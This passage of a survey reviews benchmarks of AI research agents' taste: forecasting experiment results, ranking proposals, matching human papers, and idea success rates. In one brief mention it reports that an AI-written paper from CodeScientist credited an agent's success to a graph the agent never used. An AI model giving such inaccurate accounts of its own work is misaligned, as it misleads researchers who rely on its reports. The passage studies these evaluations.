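The fresh copy's forecasts were also about as accurate. Kanke measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

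where the outcome is 1 if the result reached the threshold and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192. Forecasting the success rate seen on the other six papers would have scored 0.240, and averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models scored 0.179. The agents knew something about how their experiments would turn out, but their extra reading and searching didn't measurably help.

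These results can't show whether agents rank experiments worse than people do, because no human researchers took part. Kanke, the only author, used models for all the judgments of quality, and two of the three auditing models were also among the six tested. In a check on one paper, the auditing models caught eight of ten planted defects and raised no false alarms, but they often disagreed about whether an experiment had followed its plan.

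The ranking test may also have unfairly penalized risky choices. The auditors ranked experiments after seeing the results, and they tended to prefer obvious experiments and ones that had reached their thresholds. An agent that sensibly ranked a risky experiment first could therefore score lower if that experiment failed. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to think hard about the order.

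### Models and people as forecasters

Some tests of forecasting include people. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which had worked better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while ordinary GPT-4.1 was right on about 52%.

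Wen and colleagues call the 52% no better than guessing, which may understate ordinary models' ability. They showed each pair in both orders and marked the model wrong if its two answers disagreed. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%.

Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, also judged 45 of the pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the fine-tuned system was right on 29. The best expert from each topic, chosen with hindsight, would together have been right on 27. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and 45 pairs is a small sample. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

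Newer models can forecast well without fine-tuning. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) invented datasets so that models couldn't remember the answers, then asked them which of three training recipes would work best. The leading models got about 76% of 500 questions right. Ten machine-learning researchers answered 50 of the questions. They averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%. The average is the fairer comparison, because even if all ten were equally skilled, luck would lift the best score to about 62%.

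With three options, guessing gives 33%. Ren and colleagues correct for this with a simple model in which the forecaster knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses the rest:

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

where k is the number of options. For the leading models, *a* is about 64%. Applying the same correction to the average researcher gives about 26%.

The models did worse when the recipes differed only in the design of the neural network. The leading models got 58–61% on these questions, Astra got 38% and the best human got 65%. The human figure probably rests on about 17 questions, so it is weak evidence that people are better at this. A more worrying result is that the models were right only 46–50% of the time when a change of dataset alone changed which recipe won. They seem to rely on which recipes usually work, whatever the dataset, and would miss cases where the usual recipe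 is wrong.

### Predicting the size of an improvement

An agent choosing between experiments also needs to know how much each could help. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) tested this on eight MLE-bench tasks, starting from solutions that would have finished near the middle of the human leaderboard. Astra, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it while still sounding reasonable. Each model implemented the changes it proposed.

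Bansal and colleagues then gave five models the code, its current score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. They could use 269 of the changes. They used R² to measure how closely the predictions followed the actual results. R² is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for one whose predictions and results fall exactly on a straight line. Guessing by coin flip whether the score would rise or fall would be right half the time.

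| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction | Gain from its top-ranked idea, as a share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from R² rather than measured in an experiment. If predictions and results follow bell curves and have correlation r, an idea predicted to be 2 standard deviations above average will turn out, on average, to be 2r standard deviations above it. The top-ranked idea's improvement over the average idea will therefore be, on average, r times the best idea's improvement. Since r is the square root of R², Opus 5.5 would get √0.49 = 70% of the best idea's improvement.

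An agent choosing among its own proposals would probably do worse than this, because all its ideas would be attempts at improvement. The test mixed in ideas that were meant to fail, which made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. But Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so random variation in training may have made the forecasts look worse than they were. All the tasks were small, with runs of at most 15 minutes, and no people made predictions for comparison.

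Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But an uncertain forecaster should make cautious predictions, since nobody can tell in advance which ideas will produce large improvements. Reversing their fitted line shows that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so by that measure its forecasts were slightly too extreme.

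### Forecasting with experience

A researcher who has worked on the same model for a year remembers many experiments that a newly started agent has never seen. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such experience helps. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments in nine settings, such as training a small language model or speeding one up, and asked Opus 5 to predict the results of further experiments.

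In five of these settings, Opus 5's ranking of the experiments was compared with the true order. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could read records from the same setting. In one setting, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89.

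Opus 5 did more than look up the most similar past experiment. For example, one proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement. But the starting version already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted this result almost exactly, even without the records of past experiments.

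Lack of experience can therefore look like poor research taste. An agent new to a codebase may choose more like experts on that codebase after reading the results of past experiments. Seeing those results could also have a drawback, since models that saw past results explored less in the biochemistry experiments by Akke and colleagues.

### A predictable experiment may teach nothing

Even a perfect forecaster can choose badly by preferring experiments whose results are easy to predict. In the arithmetic project, suppose the two possible causes of failure, too few long sums and awkward chunks, are equally likely. The researcher has money for one experiment, and can either add many more long sums or make the model read one digit at a time. Adding sums would probably help a little whatever the cause, while reading digit by digit would probably help only if chunking is the problem.

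| | Add long sums | Read one digit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of improvement if data are the cause | 98% | 10% |
| Chance of improvement if chunking is the cause | 92% | 90% |
| Overall chance of improvement | 95% | 50% |
| Expected Brier score of a perfect forecaster | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expected information about the cause | 0.015 bits | 0.53 bits |

One bit is the information needed to settle a fifty-fifty question completely. To calculate the last row, let H(p) be the uncertainty about an event with probability p:

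H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

expected information = H(overall chance) − average of H(chance under each cause)

Reading one digit at a time gives H(0.5) − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. An improvement would raise the probability that chunking is the cause from 50% to 90%. An improvement from adding long sums would only lower it to about 48%. Reading one digit at a time, the experiment whose result is harder to forecast, is about 36 times as informative.

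Uncertainty alone doesn't make an experiment worth running, though. If the score were so noisy that an improvement had a 50% chance under either explanation, the result would be just as hard to predict but wouldn't help show which explanation was right. A researcher has to forecast what would happen under each explanation to recognise a useful experiment, so forecasting is part of good judgment but isn't enough by itself.

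The better choice also depends on the goal. Someone who needs a higher score by Friday should probably add the long sums, because that has a 95% chance of helping. Someone who wants to know why the model fails should change how it reads numbers. Tests that reward the highest score favour the safer experiment, so they are less suitable for judging agents on open questions.

In rTaste, whether an experiment reached its threshold was a poor guide to how informative it was. In half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, the reviewing models still found informative evidence, usually against the hypothesis. In a fifth of the sound experiments that reached their thresholds, the evidence was inconclusive. The choice of threshold could also decide whether an experiment counted as a success. Four attempts on one paper tested the same idea, and the reviewing models thought all four results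 supported it. But three agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

When past results aren't enough to decide which experiment is worth running, an agent can run small pilot experiments first. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and reports better research results with less use of the model.

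### Good proposals and good picks

An agent can write good proposals without being able to tell which of them are best. If three of its five proposals are worth running, a random pick is good 60% of the time, but if only one is, that falls to 20% and the agent depends much more on its ranking. In rTaste, the larger models were close to three in five and the smaller ones to one in five. A test that scores only the final pick doesn't show whether an agent succeeded because it writes good proposals or because it recognises them.

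Bansal and colleagues asked models to propose changes that would improve the score. Fable 5.1's proposals did so 88% of the time, compared with 62% for Astra's and 52% for Kimi K3's. But Fable 5.1 and Astra were almost equally good at predicting whether changes across the whole collection would raise or lower the score, so forecasting ability alone doesn't explain why Fable 5.1's proposals worked more often.

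Better picking can also help without changing how proposals are generated. In *AI Research Preference Models*, adding a model that predicts the most promising candidates raised a research agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale that makes different tasks comparable. Letting that model run small pilots raised the score to 0.729. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found that small fine-tuned models can compare ideas at least as well as leading models. The researchers have not yet tested how much this helps when shortlisting ideas.

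A forecaster can also rank most candidates correctly and still miss the few best ones. Wang and colleagues therefore had Opus 5 pick three of 16 candidates. When it had records from the same setting, the gain it lost by missing the best candidate fell by an average of 58%. But when an agent could choose 24 experiments over several rounds and learn from each result, starting with those records improved its best result by only 16%. Prior judgment probably matters less when agents get feedback along the way, as they do in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal.

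### Choosing the next direction

Most of these tests are about picking the experiment that will work rather than the question that deserves attention. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, came closer to testing the choice of question. They took 19 recent machine-learning papers and extracted each paper's goal, results and suggestions for future work. They paired these suggestions with alternatives from the future-work sections of similar papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded the suggestions and alternatives in the same style and checked that each alternative was plausible and different from all of the original paper's suggestions.

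In one paper, for example, researchers trained agents to search biomedical literature. They suggested giving the agents tools for following citations and judging how reliable a source is. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. Eight models chose between the two options in each of 80 such pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.

The models judged each pair twice, once in each order. They picked the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, with Llama 4 Maverick lowest and Gemini 3 Pro highest. Random picking would give 25%. The models picked the alternative both times in 15% to 36% of pairs, and in the rest their answer changed with the order.

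A low score doesn't necessarily mean poor taste, because the alternatives came from real research plans and some may have been better than the authors' own. Trehan and Chopra therefore don't treat the authors' direction as the correct answer. A program that picked the option whose text was closer to the project description would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs, more than any model did, without judging the research. Tests that compare models with expert ratings of proposals have a similar problem, since the experts may be wrong.

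Trehan and Chopra also asked ten people to judge 23 of the pairs, and they chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. The people saw each pair in only one order, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores. A rough conversion is possible, because a model that changed its answer must have picked the authors' direction in one of the two orders:

single-order score = consistent choices of the authors' direction + half of the inconsistent choices

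By this calculation, the models range from 55% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, with Opus 4.5 at 64%. The models agreed with the authors about as often as these people did, although the people judged fewer pairs and six of the ten had only a bachelor's degree. Experienced researchers might agree with the authors more often, or might have better reasons to disagree.

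## Comparing agents' choices with those of human researchers

Evaluators can judge an agent's choice of research direction by asking experienced researchers which proposals they prefer, or by waiting to see what the field publishes. Neither method measures directly whether the choice was right. Suppose the model in the arithmetic project fails because it reads numbers in awkward chunks, but most experts suspect the training data and spend the next year publishing papers about longer sums. An agent that proposed the chunking experiment would have made the best choice but would score badly by both methods.

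How far agreement falls short of accuracy depends on how reliable the experts are. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and an expert and an agent make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × expert's accuracy − 1) × (2 × agent's accuracy − 1)

If the expert is right 80% of the time, a perfect agent would agree with the expert 80% of the time, and another expert just as good would agree only 68% of the time. Experts may also share mistakes, since they read the same papers and often trained in the same groups, which would make them agree more often without being more accurate.

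### Which proposals experts prefer

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test how well models predict the preferences of AI safety researchers. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals for a final set of 45 questions. One question asked how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test hadn't thought of.

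Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a pair only if the same researcher, after the discussion, had scored both with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

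Each model had to pick which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Fable 5 picked correctly 60% of the time, and the other 18 models did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would pick correctly 77% of the time. They had to estimate this because the two proposals often answered different questions, so there was often no other researcher who had scored both. Instead, they compared scores drawn from people who hadn't discussed the proposals with the original researcher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, so 77% may be slightly low.

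If the researchers are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. Fable 5 would then be right about 64% of the time.

Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from luck. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly a 38% chance that at least one would score above that range. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. This makes luck less likely, although both checks used the same few pairs.

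Part of the shortfall seems to come from the format of the test. The instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and its 60% overall score come from the same runs, it got only about 23% of the 18 same-question pairs right, much worse than guessing. The models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs when Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, which is clear evidence of under-elicitation. Human agreement on pairs from different questions was about 79%, so Fable 5 still trailed by about 10 points, but 74 pairs are too few to measure that gap precisely.

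### How often the experts agree

Before any discussion or filtering, other researchers agreed with a preference only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68%, but not through discussion alone.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
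| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. Requiring a two-point difference raised agreement further, to 83%, but left fewer than 20 comparisons between proposals for the same question, so the benchmark mostly compares proposals for different questions.

TASTE therefore tests taste only on the minority of pairs on which experts agree. For a typical pair in the original collection, a model whose choice differed from one researcher's would have about an even chance of matching another's.

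The recorded discussions suggest that only some of the researchers' disagreements lacked a correct answer. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that experiments could in principle settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. Only 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Two researchers who weigh these differently can both have good taste, and an agent can't match both of them.

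Agreement may also have been low because many pairs of proposals were nearly equal in quality. All the proposals came from one model, and the scaffold had already removed the weaker ones.

### A year of papers as the answer key

In IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues compared agents' proposals with papers that researchers released between January and August 2026, rather than asking for preferences. The papers covered machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Each agent could search only literature from 2025 or earlier and had 20 steps to write one proposal. Some agents got only a description of the field. Others also got a topic, a list of the field's most common tasks and methods, or a topic along with access to other agents' proposals. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals.

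To compare ideas, a language model first summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For every human paper, the software finds the five most similar proposals, and another language model compares them with the paper heading by heading. A heading counts as covered if at least one of the five proposals matches it. The score is the share of headings covered across all the human papers, with more weight on headings that rarely match:

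weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on that heading)

In machine learning systems, 28% of papers matched another paper's problem, but only 4% matched another's approach. Rarer matches get more weight, so a match on the problem has a weight of 1.8 and a match on the approach 4.6.

Zhong and colleagues then scored the 2026 papers against one another to find the human level. On average, agents reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The human level for ideas is only 10.5% to 13.9%, because even papers from the same field seldom share an approach or a plan. The agents' raw scores for ideas therefore averaged about 2%.

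The human papers had an advantage because each had far more possible matches. A field contained up to 5,188 papers, while a typical group contained 300 proposals. But when Zhong and colleagues enlarged the groups for two models to match the number of papers, the models' scores levelled off well below the human level.

Timing is a more serious problem. Someone who released a paper in August 2026 could read that spring's papers and try the year's new models, while the agents couldn't search anything from 2026. Two papers may also match because both respond to the same news. Proposals researchers wrote in December 2025 would be a fairer human baseline. Four of the six models may have seen some 2026 papers in training, but this evidently didn't help, since they reached about 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models.

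The choice of models also limits the result. Zhong and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Several of these are small or built for speed, and none was among the strongest models of 2026. In rTaste, bigger models' experiments were worth running far more often than smaller models' were, so leading models might do better here too. But their scores are hard to predict, because Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas even though expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

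### Directions and approaches

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions a field works on more readily than its concrete approaches. For example, some language models consist of many "experts", only a few of which process each word, and fetching one that isn't in memory wastes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers trained the part of the model that selects experts to favour recently used ones. One agent running Qwen3.8-27B proposed much the same idea. Another agent running the same model proposed predicting which experts a prompt would need and fetching them early. This addresses the same problem and might work well, but it doesn't count as a match with the paper's approach.

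The table shows how many papers by human researchers in machine learning systems had a match under each heading. The agents in the table were given a topic.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Human papers also match each other's approaches much less often than each other's problems, so much of the gap between the two is not specific to AI. As a percentage of the human match rate, Llama 4 Scout reached 35% for problems and 22% for approaches, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 6% and 2.5%. Both models did worse on approaches even by this measure, but they also missed most of the specific problems that people chose.

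The evidence that agents find the right directions is based on broader labels. Zhong and colleagues tagged each document in automated research with its task and method, then compared human papers with an equal number of proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents that had a topic and could read each other's work covered most of what people worked on when tasks and methods were counted separately, and about half when combinations of the two were counted.

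But giving an agent a topic means choosing much of its direction for it. When the agents got only a description of the field, they kept returning to the same few tasks, using 36 different task tags between them, while the human papers used 200.

### Good designs for less important questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the opposite weakness in political economy. Their test, SnyderBench, uses the work of James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former advisor. Nineteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, and each made 15 attempts to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics.

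Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were PhD candidates in American politics who weren't very familiar with Snyder's work. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from whatever led those states to adopt it. From January 2026, almost all the leading models had better designs than Snyder's papers. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected, such as when a candidate wins by a handful of votes. But their questions were mostly no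 better than his, and graders often found them much less valuable.

Comparing the models with Snyder's papers probably exaggerates the contrast between designs and questions. Many of the papers are decades old, and standards for research design have risen since, so a well-read student might also improve on some of his designs. His questions are harder to improve on, because asking an important question is usually part of why a paper becomes highly cited. Most political scientists would probably also come up with worse questions than his. Nobody carried out the models' studies, so a design could look convincing even if the data it needs don't exist.

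The human graders also did not consistently agree about which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether a good research question is a "relational good", something people value because a human created it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the graders didn't know who wrote each proposal, although they may sometimes have guessed.

Random grading can't explain the result either, since the models would then have won about half the comparisons on questions. If they consistently lost, either the human graders shared a weak preference or the consistency came from the AI graders.

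### Is the question or the method weaker?

The two studies use "method" differently. In IdeaTaste, an approach is usually a new technique, and a problem may have many good techniques that nobody has published. In SnyderBench, a design applies known tools to a question, and textbooks give rules for making a design credible. A model can learn those rules, so agents may be good at designing studies and still differ from people in the techniques they invent.

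The strength of the models may explain more of the conflict. Hall and Myers also found that almost every model from before 2026 produced weak designs, so the lighter models in IdeaTaste may have a weakness that leading models have since overcome. That would fit Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Opus 5.5 beats the best experts at choosing experiments when it can see a score.

The studies conflict less about the choice of questions than their conclusions suggest. The agents in IdeaTaste covered a wide range of directions mainly when someone gave them topics, and those that chose freely covered few. The results suggest that lighter models are weak at choosing both questions and methods, while leading models now choose methods well where the standards are clear but remain weaker at choosing questions. The conclusion about leading models depends heavily on one comparison with the best-known work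 of one exceptional researcher.

### Ideas close to existing work

Agents also tended to return to the same tasks in a much larger collection of ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had agents generate 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Each agent began with five related papers, and most could search for more. The prompts asked for novel ideas, and one asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

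Tang and Yang used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. They then measured

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between two lists

Two AI ideas in the same research area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords, while the later human papers covered 36.5%.

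Some of this difference comes from how the comparison was set up. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers only for a tool while studying something else, whereas the agents had to build on all five. A collection of human papers also has thousands of authors, and a single researcher who had to produce hundreds of ideas would repeat themselves too. But even ideas from different models were closer together, at 0.570, than human papers.

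Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion weights. But GPT-5.4, the strongest, produced the narrowest ideas and stayed closest to its starting papers, so the narrowing probably isn't just a weakness of small models.

How far ideas moved from the starting papers depended heavily on the scaffold. Ideas from a single prompt had a distance of 0.265, while those from Agent Laboratory, a scaffold in which several agents discuss and revise a proposal, reached 0.382, close to the human distance of 0.410. But Agent Laboratory's ideas covered 25.0% of the next year's keywords, compared with 33.1% for the single prompt, so moving further from existing work did not bring the ideas closer to what researchers took up next.

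Newer models may also overestimate how original their ideas are. In biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, Anthropic found that it overestimated the novelty of "minor variations to existing work", according to a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An agent that mistakes such variations for new ideas would have little reason to look further.

Tang and Yang also found that the human papers most similar to the AI ideas had fewer citations than the human follow-on papers. Citations are another possible standard, and Baig and colleagues list several attempts to use them to measure research taste.

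Three models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, were poor at predicting citations. Given short descriptions of 38 papers on training language models to reason, they produced rankings that bore little relation to how quickly the papers had gained citations. Longer descriptions of the methods hardly helped. No human researchers attempted the task, so the result doesn't show that the models were worse than people. Citations also depend on an author's fame and on fashion, so a model could judge research well and still predict citations badly.

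### Good ideas that people would miss

These comparisons could penalise an agent for a good idea that people haven't had yet. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking eleven experienced reviewers to judge 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were papers from 2026 and half were proposals by agents, of which 48 matched a human paper and 48 did not. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

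| | Proposals with a match | Proposals without a match | All human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39.2 | 37.9 | 49.5 |
| Contribution | 45.5 | 45.1 | 54.0 |
| Feasibility | 66.2 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 | 70.7 |

The proposals without a match scored below the human papers on every measure, and furthest below on expected success. They should have received high ratings if the agents had mostly found good directions that people had missed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

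That seems right about the average proposal, but in the same ratings, proposals with and without a match scored almost equally, both overall and for contribution. An agent could therefore move much closer to the human level in IdeaTaste without reviewers rating its proposals noticeably higher. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that matching doesn't measure merit.

The comparison also favours the human papers because people seldom publish ideas that failed, which could explain part of the 20-point difference in expected success. The reviewers labelled 86% of the agents' proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-written, so prejudice against AI could also have lowered the proposals' ratings.

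A few proposals can also be good even when the average is low. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 16 proposals had an average contribution rating of 63.5, against 54.0 for the human papers. One reviewer gave 75 out of 100 to an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 and took it for a human paper. A real 2026 paper received 25 from a reviewer who thought an AI had written it. Such cases matter more than the average to someone who can pick out the best proposals.

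Expected success is an expert opinion, so this check on one standard relies on the other. Reviewers would give low marks both to a bad idea and to a good one that contradicted their beliefs, and only running the experiment would show which it was.

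## How often research ideas fail, human and AI

Most ideas that researchers test disappoint, so an agent's failed direction is, by itself, little evidence that the agent chooses badly. To judge agents by their failures, we need to know how often people fail at similar work, which people rarely record.

### Why human failures are hard to count

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Sungmin Lee, 2026) collects several measurements of how rarely failures appear in published papers. In one, Scheel and colleagues compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

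Suppose the true success rate for all psychology studies is 44%, so that 44 of every 100 studies succeed and 56 fail. If journals published all 44 successes, they could publish only about two of the failures and still have successes make up 96% of published studies. The true rate may be higher than 44%, since researchers may choose Registered Reports for their riskier hypotheses, but most failures must still be missing or presented as successes. Many never become manuscripts. Franco and colleagues found that researchers didn't write up about two thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

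In machine learning, weak comparisons can also make a method look successful. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In about 76 of them (93%), the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods. But about 60 of those claims (79%) relied on a weak version of the standard method, leaving about 16 based on a fair comparison. Some of the other 60 methods might also have won a fair comparison, so 16 in 82 isn't the success rate, which can't be calculated from the published record.

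Medicine has better records because regulators must approve each drug. More than 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail to win approval, even though experts selected them from a much larger number. A high failure rate is therefore compatible with expert judgment when the final test is hard.

### Three ways to count 21 successes

AI systems leave better records than people because software can log every attempt. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for methods better than the best published one. Its three tasks were to speed up text generation, detect AI-written text, and find out which agent in a group had caused a failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed the research and Claude 4 Opus wrote the code.

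DeepScientist produced about 5,000 ideas. A language model scored each idea for usefulness, quality and how much the system could learn from exploring it, and the system used these scores to pick about 1,100 ideas to test. Only 21 led to progress. Three experts then examined 300 of the failed attempts and found that about 60% had ended early because of errors in the code. If the same was true of all the failures, the success rate could be any of these:

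21 / 5,000 = 0.4% of all ideas

21 / 1,100 = 1.9% of the ideas it tried to test

21 / (21 + 0.4 × 1,079) ≈ 4.6% of the ideas it tested with working code

Bad execution therefore accounts for much of the low success rate, which doesn't fit the view that agents code well but choose ideas badly. But these were 2025 models, and about 19 in 20 ideas failed even when the code worked.

DeepScientist also picked ideas better than chance. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task, the success rate was effectively zero. If random ideas had succeeded 1.9% of the time, 300 tests would have produced about six successes, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.3%. In Kanke's rTaste, by contrast, agents ranked their own five proposals little better than chance. Discarding hopeless ideas from a pool of thousands is probably easier than ranking five reasonable ones,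 and DeepScientist could also use the results of its earlier experiments.

The other often-quoted success rate is 2 in 100, from *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a system that combines ideas from pairs of papers and runs experiments on AI agents in simulated environments. In an early pilot, the system generated and tested 100 ideas without human help, and two of the results passed the team's review. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

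In the main study, a human expert picked 50 ideas from a pool of about 2,000 and added brief comments. The system tried each idea five times and reported 19 discoveries. Three outside reviewers read the resulting papers and passed 13 of the discoveries. One of the researchers then read the code, repeated the experiments with more data, and confirmed only six. One rejected paper credited an agent's success to a graph it had built, but the agent never used the graph and picked its actions at random.

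### Why these rates don't compare

Each of these rates depends on what its authors counted as an attempt and as a success.

| What people or AI tried | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist's tested ideas | Progress beyond the best published method | 1.9% |
| CodeScientist's pilot ideas | A result that passed internal review | 2% |
| CodeScientist's human-selected ideas | A sound and slightly new result, after outside and internal review | 12% |
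| Drug candidates in clinical trials | Approval | Under 10% |
| Registered Reports in psychology | A positive result | 44% |

CodeScientist's successes include negative findings, such as one that a language model is bad at choosing resistors that add up to a given value. Such a result would be a failure by DeepScientist's criteria. Jansen and colleagues warn that their study can't show what share of the system's ideas lead to discoveries, because a person filtered the ideas first.

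People filter their ideas too, mostly in their heads. In the arithmetic project, a researcher might think of 40 explanations for the wrong sums, dismiss 30 within a minute, discuss ten with colleagues, test four and publish one. That researcher's success rate is 2.5% of the ideas thought of, 10% of those discussed or 25% of those tested. DeepScientist's 5,000 ideas include ones that a person would have dismissed without writing down, so its 0.4% success rate can't be compared with the rate for ideas that people considered worth testing.

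The success rate also depends on how many attempts each idea gets. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, by Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), describes a system that starts from a published method and has up to 50 rounds to revise its idea until the result beats that method. If a worthless idea had a 3% chance of looking better by luck in each round, it would appear to succeed within 50 rounds 78% of the time. A researcher who tries each idea only once will have a much lower success rate, even with equally good ideas.

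### Experts carry out human and AI ideas

A fair comparison would have the same kind of people carry out human and AI ideas under the same rules. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with ideas from an earlier study by the same team. In that study, researchers and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Expert reviewers had scored the AI ideas higher.

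For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited researchers who had written about 15 papers on average. The participants chose topics they knew, and each received a random idea on one of those topics without learning whether a person or a model had proposed it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers from 1 to 10 and the code from 1 to 5.

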